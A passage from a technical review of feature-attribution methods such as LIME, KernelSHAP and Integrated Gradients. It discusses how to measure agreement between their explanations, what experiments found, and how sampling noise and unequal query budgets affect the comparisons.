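Here k̄ is the average set size. For M sets, si² = M/(M − 1) · pi(1 − pi), where pi is the fraction of the sets that contain feature i. For A and B with k = 3, Φ is 0.17, the same as Kuncheva's index. Φ also handles more than two sets and has confidence intervals. These intervals suit repeated runs of one method, but not a comparison of a few different methods, because the methods aren't independent samples.

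### Near-zero features can dominate a rank correlation

Suppose only five words of a 50-word text affect the score, and two methods rank these five identically. The other 45 words have attributions close to zero, so sampling noise determines their order. On average, Spearman's coefficient is then only 0.27 and pairwise agreement is 0.60, even though the methods agree on the five words that affect the score.

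*DifFRACT* (2026) found a milder version of this when it compared predicted and measured influences inside an image-generating model. In the part that processes text, the median Spearman coefficient was 0.56, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks, was 0.76. Predictions agreed well with measurements for the strong influences, but noise determined the order among influences with similar predicted values.

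Using the values also has a drawback. Pearson's correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it becomes unstable when the attributions within a list are nearly equal, as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out. For example, the correlation between (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) is −0.5, although the two lists are practically the same and their cosine similarity is above 0.999.

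### Ties, signs and units

Ties are common, especially when software sets the attributions of unselected features to exactly zero. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives tied features their average rank, *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) breaks ties at random, and Hwang and colleagues keep whatever order the sorting routine returns. If a routine always puts tied features in column order, two attributions with the same zeros will seem to agree on the order of features that neither ranked.

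In the earlier three-feature example, both groups of methods give the first two features equal scores. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Spearman's coefficient between them is −1 if tied features get their average rank, but either −0.5 or −1 if ties are broken at random.

Pairwise rank agreement, as Krishna and colleagues define it, records only whether the first feature of a pair is more important than the second. If one method ties the two features and the other doesn't, the result depends on which column comes first. Tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties, avoids this problem. *MCIR* (2026) converts tau-b into a disagreement score, (1 − τb)/2, and reports it alongside the Jaccard index of the top features.

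Ranking features by signed values instead of absolute values can reverse a result. For A and B, it changes Spearman's coefficient from 0.3 to −0.3, mainly because the signed ranking puts feature 2 last in A and first in B. Pirie and colleagues' formula ranks signed values, whereas Krishna and colleagues use absolute values for their top-k sets. Absolute values are suited to finding which features mattered, but the signs need a separate check. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two attributions with identical magnitudes, a Spearman coefficient of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. They give this as a reason to use both coefficients, but the two differ because their ranking ignores signs.

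Converting to ranks removes differences in scale between methods, but not differences in units between features. If a column records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, its slope shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and income can fall from first place to last even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The investigator should multiply each slope by the feature's change from the baseline, or at least by the feature's standard deviation, before ranking.

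### Averages can hide opposite rankings

Researchers usually average a measure over many inputs. If two methods have a rank correlation of 0.9 on 80 inputs and −0.6 on 20, the average is 0.6, even though the methods tend to rank the features in opposite orders on a fifth of the inputs. Krishna and colleagues found negative correlations on multiple inputs for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods they tested on COMPAS.

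Averaging the attributions before comparing them hides even more of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between two methods' overall rankings of recording channels. But for some channels that ranked high overall, such as pulse, the methods agreed relatively little on individual predictions.

### Measures based on neighbouring inputs

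Pirie and colleagues compare how two methods relate an input to others, instead of comparing its two attributions directly. Their measure, case alignment, works as follows:

1. Compute attributions with both methods for the input Q and for a collection of other inputs, and convert them to ranks.
2. Find the inputs C1, C2, … whose rankings under method A are closest to Q's.
3. Measure how far these neighbours are from Q under method B, and rescale the distances so that the nearest input gets an alignment of 1 and the farthest gets 0.
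4. Average the alignments, giving more weight to neighbours that are closer under A: Σ (1 − DA)·align / Σ (1 − DA), where DA is the distance under A.

Suppose Q has two neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3 under A, with alignments of 0.8 and 0.4 under B. The result is (0.9·0.8 + 0.7·0.4)/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.63. Starting from B's neighbours can give a different value, so Pirie and colleagues average the two directions.

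A high value means that inputs with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under the other, but the two methods may still rank different features highest. If method B always reversed method A's ranking, the distances between inputs would stay the same, so comparing A with B would give the same value as comparing A with itself. With query-only access, the measure also requires many queries, because both methods have to be run on every neighbour.

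### A small set of measures is enough

Three numbers per input cover most purposes:

- **Feature agreement, corrected for chance.** It tests what readers of a short list care about. The investigator should fix k before seeing the results and also report one smaller and one larger value.
- **The share of shared top features with the same sign.** For A and B this is 1 of 2. Krishna and colleagues' sign agreement can be low because the methods picked different features or because the signs differ, and this share separates the two.
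- **Cosine similarity of the signed values, compared with its shuffled average.** It gives near-zero features little weight. If the attributions have different units that can't be converted, tau-b is the better choice, limited to features that at least one method puts clearly above its noise floor (the disagreement between repeated runs of the same method).

Rank agreement is too brittle to include. If two methods order ten features identically, except that one moves the last feature to the top, every position changes, so rank agreement is 0 even though pairwise agreement is 0.8. For images, the first two measures need regions as features, because a list of top pixels has little meaning. Across many inputs, the median, the lowest tenth and the share of inputs at or below chance are more informative than the mean alone.

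## Which methods agree in experiments?

In experiments, methods that measure similar quantities usually agree most, as theory predicts, but how much they agree depends heavily on the data and the model. Most later work builds on the study by Krishna and colleagues, first released in 2022 and published in final form in 2024. It combines interviews, measurements on four datasets, and a user study of how people choose between conflicting attributions.

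### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so these shares are probably higher than among data scientists in general.

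Most of the 25 interviewees said that two explanations disagree if they have different top features (21), give a top feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also counted it as a disagreement if two features of special interest swapped order. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

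### On tables, the gradient methods form two groups

The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which makes 15 pairs. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with 7 features for 4,937 defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network on each dataset. They increased the number of samples per explanation until the attributions barely changed, and settled on 2,000.

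The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed more. This pattern held across measures, values of k and models.

For logistic regression, theory predicts this split. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features by their coefficients, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (with a zero baseline) rank them by coefficient times value. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds multiplies every slope by the same factor, so these rankings don't change.

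A similar argument applies to the neural network, which used ReLU units (these keep positive values and set negative ones to zero). Without bias terms, the output of such a network changes at a constant rate along the straight line from zero to the input, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients would again be equal, but bias terms can make them differ.

Even when methods agreed well on average, they sometimes ranked features in opposite orders for individual defendants. In the final version of the study, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple COMPAS inputs, up from 10 in an earlier version. Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as non-trivial if feature agreement is below 0.75 or rank correlation is below 0.50. The first threshold is lenient on COMPAS because it is barely above the 0.71 expected by chance.

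### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright, in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested whether attributions match true effects. They generated data in which each of 12 features had a separate effect on the outcome, trained neural networks on the data, and repeated this 200 times. For each feature, they then correlated its attributions with its true contributions over 1,000 test inputs.

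For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad were scattered around zero. A linear effect has the same slope at every input, so the gradient stays constant while the contribution changes with the feature's value. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline, Shapley-based methods for neural networks and the query-only method SHAP all correlated strongly with the true contributions. Gradient times input did well on linear effects and worse on non-linear ones.

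The gradient methods did much better in another simulation, in which only 10 of 20 features had any effect. When the effects were linear, the methods separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Estimated gradients can therefore show which columns of a table a model uses, even if they don't show how much each column contributed to one applicant's score.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their simulations are weak evidence for this because they contain no interactions or correlated features. In an additive model, the masking methods must agree once they share a baseline, so the simulations leave out the other main source of disagreement.

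Changing the baseline can change a feature ranking without changing the correlation between attributions. For example, if the model is x1 + x2, where x1 averages 0 and x2 averages 5, the contributions for the input (1, 5.5) are (1, 5.5) with a baseline of zero and (1, 0.5) with the averages as the baseline. The top feature is x2 in the first case and x1 in the second. Yet across many inputs, the two attributions for x2 correlate perfectly because they always differ by exactly 5.

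### Few of the tested pairs need only queries

Of the 15 pairs in the Krishna study, only LIME with KernelSHAP works with queries alone. It was also the only pair that could be tested on the random forests and boosted trees. But for tabular data, an investigator could estimate the neural network's gradients by finite differences. With 20 features, a two-sided estimate of one gradient takes 40 queries, and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes 4,000. The pattern of agreement on tabular data should therefore also hold with query-only access, at least for smooth models and outputs given to enough decimal places.

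The results for gradient methods on text and photographs mostly describe what someone with the model's weights would find. They are unlikely to carry over to a model that can only be queried, because queries can't provide gradients for words and give only rough estimates for single pixels.

### LIME and KernelSHAP agree closely on image regions

For images, Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP used regions as features and agreed closely:

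| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

LIME and KernelSHAP can easily agree in this experiment. The regions came from the segmentation maps of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and most of these maps have only a few regions. Five regions allow 32 masks, so the 100 perturbations that Krishna and colleagues used could cover nearly all of them. The two methods then work from almost the same scores and differ mainly in how they weight them.

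The gradient methods, which used single pixels as features, hardly agreed. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and Krishna and colleagues describe the disagreement between the other gradient methods as similarly strong. Even the pairs of methods that agreed on tabular data therefore disagreed here.

The size of the features may explain the contrast between regions and pixels. But the methods also changed, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether feature size or the choice of method caused the contrast. A fairer test would sum each gradient method's attributions within each region and compare the totals.

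Later summaries sometimes omit these differences. Sarpong and Commey say the study found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, but this is not true of LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions.

### On text, the results for LIME and SHAP conflict

For text, Krishna and colleagues used the AG News dataset and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text, so unrelated rankings would have a feature agreement of about 0.25. The gradient and gradient times input had an agreement of 0.61. LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113.

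Kamp and colleagues found the opposite for a similar pair. They applied DistilBERT, a small model with the transformer architecture that current language models use, to pairs of sentences. Of all the methods they compared, LIME agreed most with Partition SHAP, a Shapley method that masks groups of neighbouring words together. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the lowest-agreement group, even when the two were paired with each other.

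The two studies differ in the model, the task, the Shapley method and the length of the texts, which averaged about 44 words in one and 21 in the other. Any of these differences could explain why LIME and Shapley estimates diverged in Krishna's study but agreed in Kamp's, so neither result shows whether the methods generally agree on text.

In a comparison on news summarisers, LIME agreed least with the other methods, but it was the only query-only method tested. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared it with attention weights, Gradient SHAP (which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines) and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. On short BBC articles, the rank correlation over sentences was 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT, but only 0.10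 between LIME and attention and 0.15 between LIME and Gradient SHAP. On longer articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the correlation between LIME and Gradient SHAP was 0.17.

### Agreement fell sharply from an LSTM to a transformer

Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, and suggested that disagreement grows with model complexity. The neural network was slightly less accurate than logistic regression on both tables.

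A clearer contrast comes from Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*. They applied five attribution methods to an LSTM and to DistilBERT, with 500 test inputs from each of five text datasets. Two datasets ask whether a film review is positive, and three ask how two texts relate to each other. The table averages their values of Kendall's tau within each type of task. Its last row covers the eight pairs that remain after leaving out each method's comparison with its own SHAP variant:

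| Pair | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, text pairs | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Average of eight pairs | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Interactions and curvature are the likely causes of the drop in agreement on reviews, since in theory they are what make these methods differ. The two models' accuracies differ by less than two percentage points on both review datasets, which is too little to explain the drop. Sampling error in LIME can't explain it either, because agreement also fell between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, neither of which uses random masks. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the extended version of the study, reports similar results with Spearman's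 and Pearson's coefficients.

Neely and colleagues also conclude that agreement is lower on text pairs than on single texts. The table shows that this difference comes from the LSTM, whose average falls from 0.66 to 0.27. DistilBERT's averages are nearly the same, at 0.10 and 0.11.

LIME was the only query-only method in the study, so the table has no pair in which both methods need only queries. LIME and Integrated Gradients disagreed on the transformer, but the results don't show whether LIME and Shapley estimates would too.

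### More features do not always mean less agreement

Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit's larger number of features may be the reason. Chance could account for some of the difference, since unrelated rankings have an expected rank agreement of 1/7 (0.14) on COMPAS and 1/20 (0.05) on German Credit.

An additional experiment in the final version further weakens the suggestion. It included two larger tables, one of forest cover and one of gas concentrations, and disagreement did not change drastically as the number of features rose from 7 to 128. The main exception was the 128-feature table, on which LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods.

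Aswani and Shetty report lower agreement on their longer articles, which averaged about 760 words, compared with 431 for the shorter ones. But they used a different summariser for each collection, so the difference may be due to the summariser. The correlation between LIME and Gradient SHAP, however, was slightly higher on the longer articles.

They then tried to reduce disagreement by dividing each article into groups of related sentences and explaining each group separately. On the longer articles, feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP for the top four sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.67. However, shorter inputs raise this measure even if the methods agree no better. Two random sets of four sentences have an expected agreement of 0.20 in a 20-sentence article and 0.67 in a group of six. Rank correlation, which has a chance level of zero at any length, did not improve. For attention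 and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies measure how well query-only methods agree on current models. The closest is *XALIGN* (2026), which compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP on German Credit, a small tabular dataset. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the structure of a tree model. The three methods gave similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status, but for some ranges of feature values, their attributions differed in size or even direction.

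Studies of language models mostly rank the methods by an outside standard instead of comparing them with each other. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) scores LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients by how well they match the words people consider important. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests LIME, occlusion and gradient methods on six language models by how well they predict changes in the score. Two methods can perform similarly on such tests and still select different words.

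*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports pairwise agreement for 116 features taken from inside a network. Integrated Gradients, another gradient method and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. The weights of a simple classifier trained on the same features had almost no correlation with any of the three. Someone who can only query the model can't repeat this comparison, because it requires access to the internal features. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also reports agreement within families of methods, for methods that attribute outputs to training examples instead of input features.

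### Which patterns recur

The effect of method family on agreement has the broadest support. Two independent studies found that methods agree less on more complex models. The evidence for an effect of feature size comes from one image dataset.

| Pattern | Evidence for it | Evidence against it or gaps | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar methods agree best | tables, most text comparisons, internal features | image pixels; Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in Kamp's study | predicts it for nearly linear models |
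| LIME agrees with Shapley estimates | image regions, short sentence pairs | news texts with an LSTM | predicts it when interactions are weak |
| Complex models lower agreement | neural network and logistic regression, transformer and LSTM | hardly tested with query-only pairs | predicts it if complexity adds interactions or curvature |
| More features lower agreement | COMPAS and German Credit | little overall change up to 128 features | makes no general prediction |
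| Larger features raise agreement | image regions and pixels | the methods changed too | predicts it if merging features removes interactions between them |

An investigator who can only query the model can therefore expect LIME and KernelSHAP to agree when there are few features and they interact weakly. The experiments don't support a general expectation for long texts or transformers, so the investigator has to measure agreement on the model in question.

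### How people choose between conflicting attributions

The user study by Krishna and colleagues also had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The paper's introduction describes them as another set of data scientists, but 12 of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews, so the two parts together involved 38 people.

Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for the neural network on COMPAS. In 68% of responses, participants said the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. This figure does not measure how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues did not choose the examples at random. According to the main text, they chose examples with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose those with the highest rank correlation.

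The participants' judgements matched the measurements for some pairs. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two methods agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed to some extent.

Participants who saw a disagreement could pick either method or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. There were at most 125 responses across 15 pairs, or about eight per pair, so the preferences for particular pairs are uncertain.

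Participants gave three main reasons for their choices. In 33% of cases, they considered one method better in general, for example because its paper was newer or had more theory behind it. In 32%, one attribution matched their intuition better, and in 23%, they said LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Industry participants cited theory more often than academics (42% compared with 25%), while academics relied more on intuition (40% compared with 26%).

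Choosing an attribution by intuition is risky when the purpose is to check a model, because one that seems implausible may reflect a real fault in the model. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

Krishna and colleagues also asked participants about disagreements in their everyday work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements and described how they resolve them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two would use a measure of faithfulness. The study's headline figure, that 86% of respondents use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

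## How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

Two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP on the same input can rank different features first, because each run queries the model with a different random sample of masks. Some of the disagreement between two methods may therefore be sampling noise rather than a difference in what they measure. An investigator can find out how much by comparing repeated runs of each method on the same input.

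### Sampling error, bias and a noisy model

Sampling error is the difference between one run's result and the result the same method would give with unlimited queries. LIME and KernelSHAP have it because they choose masks at random, and KernelSHAP often also draws its background sample at random. Gradient estimates have it because they add random noise to the input. Occlusion and finite differences with a fixed step use no randomness, so they return the same numbers every time if the model is deterministic.

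Bias is the error that remains after averaging many runs. The LIME library's ridge penalty, for example, pulls coefficients towards zero in every run. To separate bias from sampling error in KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee explained one prediction from census data 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was sampling error. They also derived a version that provably has no bias, but across four datasets it needed 24 to 1,269 times as many masks as the original to reach the same accuracy.

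The model itself can add noise if it returns different scores for the same input, as hosted language models often do. Sending the unaltered input several times will reveal whether it does. Covert and Lee show that the Shapley values of the average score equal the average of the Shapley values over the model's random outcomes, so the investigator doesn't have to repeat each query until its average settles. Using those queries on new masks instead reduces both the model's noise and the noise from sampling masks.

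### Four times the queries halve the error

Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of queries. In the three-feature example, each random order gives x3 exactly 0.3 but x1 either 1 or 0. The credits for x1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so their average over n orders has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Separating x1's true value of 0.5 from 0.3 by two standard errors requires

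2 · 0.5/√n = 0.2, so n = 25

With 5 orders, x3 overtakes x1 or x2 in 38% of runs. With 25 orders, it does so in 4%. (Eight queries would settle this small example exactly, but larger inputs leave no choice but to sample.)

The number of orders needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between two features. If x3 were worth 0.45 instead of 0.3, the same certainty would take 400 orders. The true values of x1 and x2 are equal, so sampling more orders can never determine which ranks higher. In each run, the one that happened to enter first more often ranks higher. A ranking can therefore keep changing from run to run even after the values have converged.

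Error bars on single features can also mislead, because whenever x1's estimate is too high, x2's is too low by the same amount. Their difference has a standard error of 1/√n, but treating the two errors as independent would give 0.71/√n. To judge whether one feature really outranks another, the investigator should measure how much their difference varies between runs.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

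If x1 enters before x2 in one order, it enters after x2 in the reverse order. Its credits in the two orders are 1 and 0, which average to exactly 0.5. One pair of orders therefore gives the exact answer for the example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), whereas 25 unpaired orders left a standard error of 0.1.

Pairing each feature order with its reverse gives exact Shapley values whenever no interaction involves more than two features. For the function x1·x2·x3, whose Shapley values are 1/3 each, averaging over one such pair gives half the credit to the first feature in the order and half to the last. Here pairing only halves the variance compared with the same number of independent orders.

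In KernelSHAP, pairing means querying each sampled mask together with its complement, which swaps the present and absent features. Suppose a run on the example draws only the masks "x1 alone" and "x2 alone", which both score 1. The regression then returns (1, 1, −0.7). These values still add up to 1.3 because KernelSHAP constrains their sum, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate. Adding the two complements to the regression corrects the result to (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

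Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing each mask with its complement works. Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two masks' scores. Pairing separates this difference from the sum of the scores, so the sum no longer distorts the fit. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that pairing improves KernelSHAP's estimates when the sample is large.

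Covert and Lee measured the gain from pairing on four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many masks for the same accuracy, and about 9 times as many on average. Pairing requires no additional queries, so it is a sensible default. It is not guaranteed to help, however, because a mask's complement gives the regression less new information than an independent mask would.

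### Estimators that model interactions

LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP by Musco and Witter, samples masks according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each mask can influence the regression. As a result, it samples every mask size equally often, whereas KernelSHAP favours nearly empty and nearly complete masks.

OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, also models interactions among three or more features. It works in three steps:

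1. Query the model with paired masks.
2. Fit boosted trees to the scores, and use them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. (In the mathematical basis the method uses, interactions of even size have no effect on Shapley values.)
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature plus these interactions, and compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at about 100 masks per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's:

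| Model explained | Features | Sampled orders | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Boosted trees, cancer data | 30 | 26 | 7.6 | 1 |
| Boosted trees, health survey | 79 | 60 | 11 | 1 |
| Boosted trees, crime data | 101 | 21 | 5.8 | 1 |

Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so if LeverageSHAP's error is 11 times OddSHAP's, it would need about 11 times as many masks to match it. At 10,000 masks, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. Its advantage was small on the two neural networks, where another method, RegressionMSR, did slightly better. With fewer than about ten masks per feature, OddSHAP cannot fit its regression and uses only the trees.

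### A narrow kernel wastes most of LIME's samples

LIME draws masks from the whole range and gives low weight to those far from the input. Tan and colleagues calculate that, for an image with 20 regions and a kernel width of 0.25, a mask with one region missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷ and a mask with half the regions missing gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only one random mask in 50,000 has at most one region missing. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit, so the coefficients shrink towards zero and their order is largely random.

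In tests on 100 photographs, two LIME runs with different random seeds shared about 11 of their top 20 regions (a Jaccard index of about 0.4), even after 2,000 samples. The calculation assumes that distance grows with the number of missing regions. The LIME library's image code uses cosine distance by default, which gives a half-empty mask a weight of about 0.5, so users should check the distance measure as well as the kernel width.

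LIME's distance weights are equivalent to keeping each region with a fixed probability, so one version of GLIME draws masks with that probability and weights them equally. Tan and colleagues report stable top-20 lists from only 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25. But at that width the probability is 0.9999999, so if the experiment followed the formula, a run of 400 masks would almost never remove anything. Every region would get the same coefficient, and a sorting routine would return them in the same order each time, so the stability would not be evidence that the rankings are reliable.

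The results at wider kernels are more informative because LIME became more stable there, and the new version still needed fewer samples for the same stability. Tan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the samples each method needs. The bound grows polynomially with the number of regions for their version and exponentially for LIME. Since it is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that LIME needs that many samples.

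### Error bars from queries already made

Covert and Lee estimate KernelSHAP's error without additional queries. They split the masks into batches, compute a separate attribution from each, and measure how much the attributions vary. If the attributions from ten batches of 200 masks have a standard deviation of 0.03 for some feature, the estimate from all 2,000 masks has a standard error of about 0.03/√10, or 0.009.

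One suggested rule is to stop sampling when the largest standard error falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. With t = 0.01, for example, the three-feature example would need 62,500 unpaired orders, compared with 25 to separate the features by two standard errors. The right threshold depends on whether people will read the exact values or only the ranking.

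Standard methods overstate the error when a run has covered most of the possible masks. An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws masks from the sample with replacement, still estimates a nonzero error when the sample contains every mask and the result is exact. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) avoids this by drawing each mask at most once and adapting the bootstrap to match. If the run has used n of the N masks in a group, each sampled mask appears once in a resample with probability n/N, and otherwise zero times or twice. When n = N, every resample is identical and the estimated error is zero.

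The new sampling method was about as accurate as the existing one in the R package *shapr*, so any improvement is in its error estimates. Aanes tested these using linear models and a single life-expectancy dataset, with mixed results. With 16 features and 400 masks, the new estimates closely matched the actual spread over 300 runs, while *shapr*'s were too small for most features. With 5 features and 14 masks, the new estimates were somewhat too small for some features, and *shapr*'s were sometimes too large.

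Slack and colleagues developed Bayesian credible intervals for attributions, but Hwang and colleagues point out that their evaluation did not address changes in ranking.

### The background sample adds noise of its own

Scoring every mask still leaves some noise if the background sample changes. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times per input, each time with a new random background of 100 rows. Their limit of 1,024 masks covers every combination of the ten features in one of their datasets, Give Me Some Credit, so the variation there came mainly from the background.

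For a transformer trained on this dataset, two runs ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. Yet on every dataset, the Euclidean distance between runs was almost always below Hwang and colleagues' reference level. Small changes in value can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal, as with x1 and x2 in the example. Rankings could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

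Replacing the random rows with a fixed summary, such as cluster averages, makes the runs agree but can bias them away from the target. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the top-three lists from clustered backgrounds differed from the full-background result by more than the reference level. For a decision tree, the share was 89% with clusters and 6% with random rows.

Noise matters less when the effect under study is large. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions across different kinds of model. It reports a variance of 0.145 between models and 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs on one model. Hwang and colleagues compared retrained versions of one kind of model, and on their two larger datasets, attributions varied more between repeated explanations than between models. A noise level measured in one setting may not hold in another.

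### The Adult study and its noise floor

Patel measured the noise floor directly in his study of predictions for 120 people in the Adult income data. He ran each method on their exact ages with different seeds and recorded how much the attribution for age changed. In the study's six conditions, he replaced each exact age with the midpoint of an age bin, using three, five or ten bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

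The table divides the median change caused by binning by this floor:

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP exceeded its floor in all six conditions, and LIME exceeded its floor in two. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, LIME exceeded its floor in only one. Without the floor for comparison, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of binning.

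Binning the data barely changed the feature rankings. The median Spearman correlation between the original and binned rankings was at least 0.979 for both LIME and KernelSHAP, and the median overlap of their top three features was 100%. On unchanged data, two runs of LIME had a median correlation of only 0.944, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

The ratio shows whether someone comparing two ordinary runs of LIME could notice the effect of binning. A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out an effect, because the floor compares different seeds, while Patel used the same seed before and after binning, which cancelled most of the sampling noise out of the measured change. A test for any effect would check whether the same-seed changes average to something other than zero.

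KernelSHAP also used twelve times as many model runs per explanation as LIME. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, giving it as many runs would divide its noise floor by about 3.5. LIME's changes would then exceed that floor in four of the six conditions, provided they stayed the same size. As a share of total attribution, LIME's noise was 5.1 times KernelSHAP's, and equal runs would reduce that to about 1.5 times. Much of the apparent difference in stability may therefore come from the difference in the number of model runs.

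### Unequal budgets can decide a comparison

The gap in budgets is larger in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026). The neural network being explained recognises disturbances, such as voltage sags, in electrical waveforms. The paper's method applies occlusion to 100 slightly different copies of the network and evaluates each copy 74 times, or 7,400 evaluations in total. LIME and KernelSHAP used 128 samples each.

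The waveforms had 40 features, and KernelSHAP used about three masks per feature. SHAP's automatic setting would have used 2,128 masks in total. KernelSHAP came last or nearly last on most measures, but this shows only how it performs with so few masks. With 58 times as many samples, its sampling error would be roughly 7.6 times smaller. Chen and colleagues state that they compared typical configurations rather than giving each method the same computational budget.

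Budget does not explain all the differences between methods in these results. Plain occlusion on the original network used 74 evaluations, fewer than LIME or KernelSHAP, yet its attributions overlapped more with the disturbances (0.715, compared with 0.639 for LIME and 0.621 for KernelSHAP). It also scored highest on monotonicity, but that measure correlates each attribution with the drop in probability when one window is removed, and occlusion computes its attributions in almost the same way. Someone with query-only access could run plain occlusion but not the 7,400-evaluation method, which needs the network's weights to create the copies.

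### Comparing methods beyond their noise

These steps separate a real difference between two methods from sampling noise:

1. Send the original input several times to see whether the model's own score varies.
2. Give both methods the same number of model runs, counting masks times background rows for KernelSHAP.
3. Run each method at least five times with different seeds. Redraw the background sample too, if an ordinary user would.
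4. Measure how well each method agrees with itself, using the same measure that will compare the methods.
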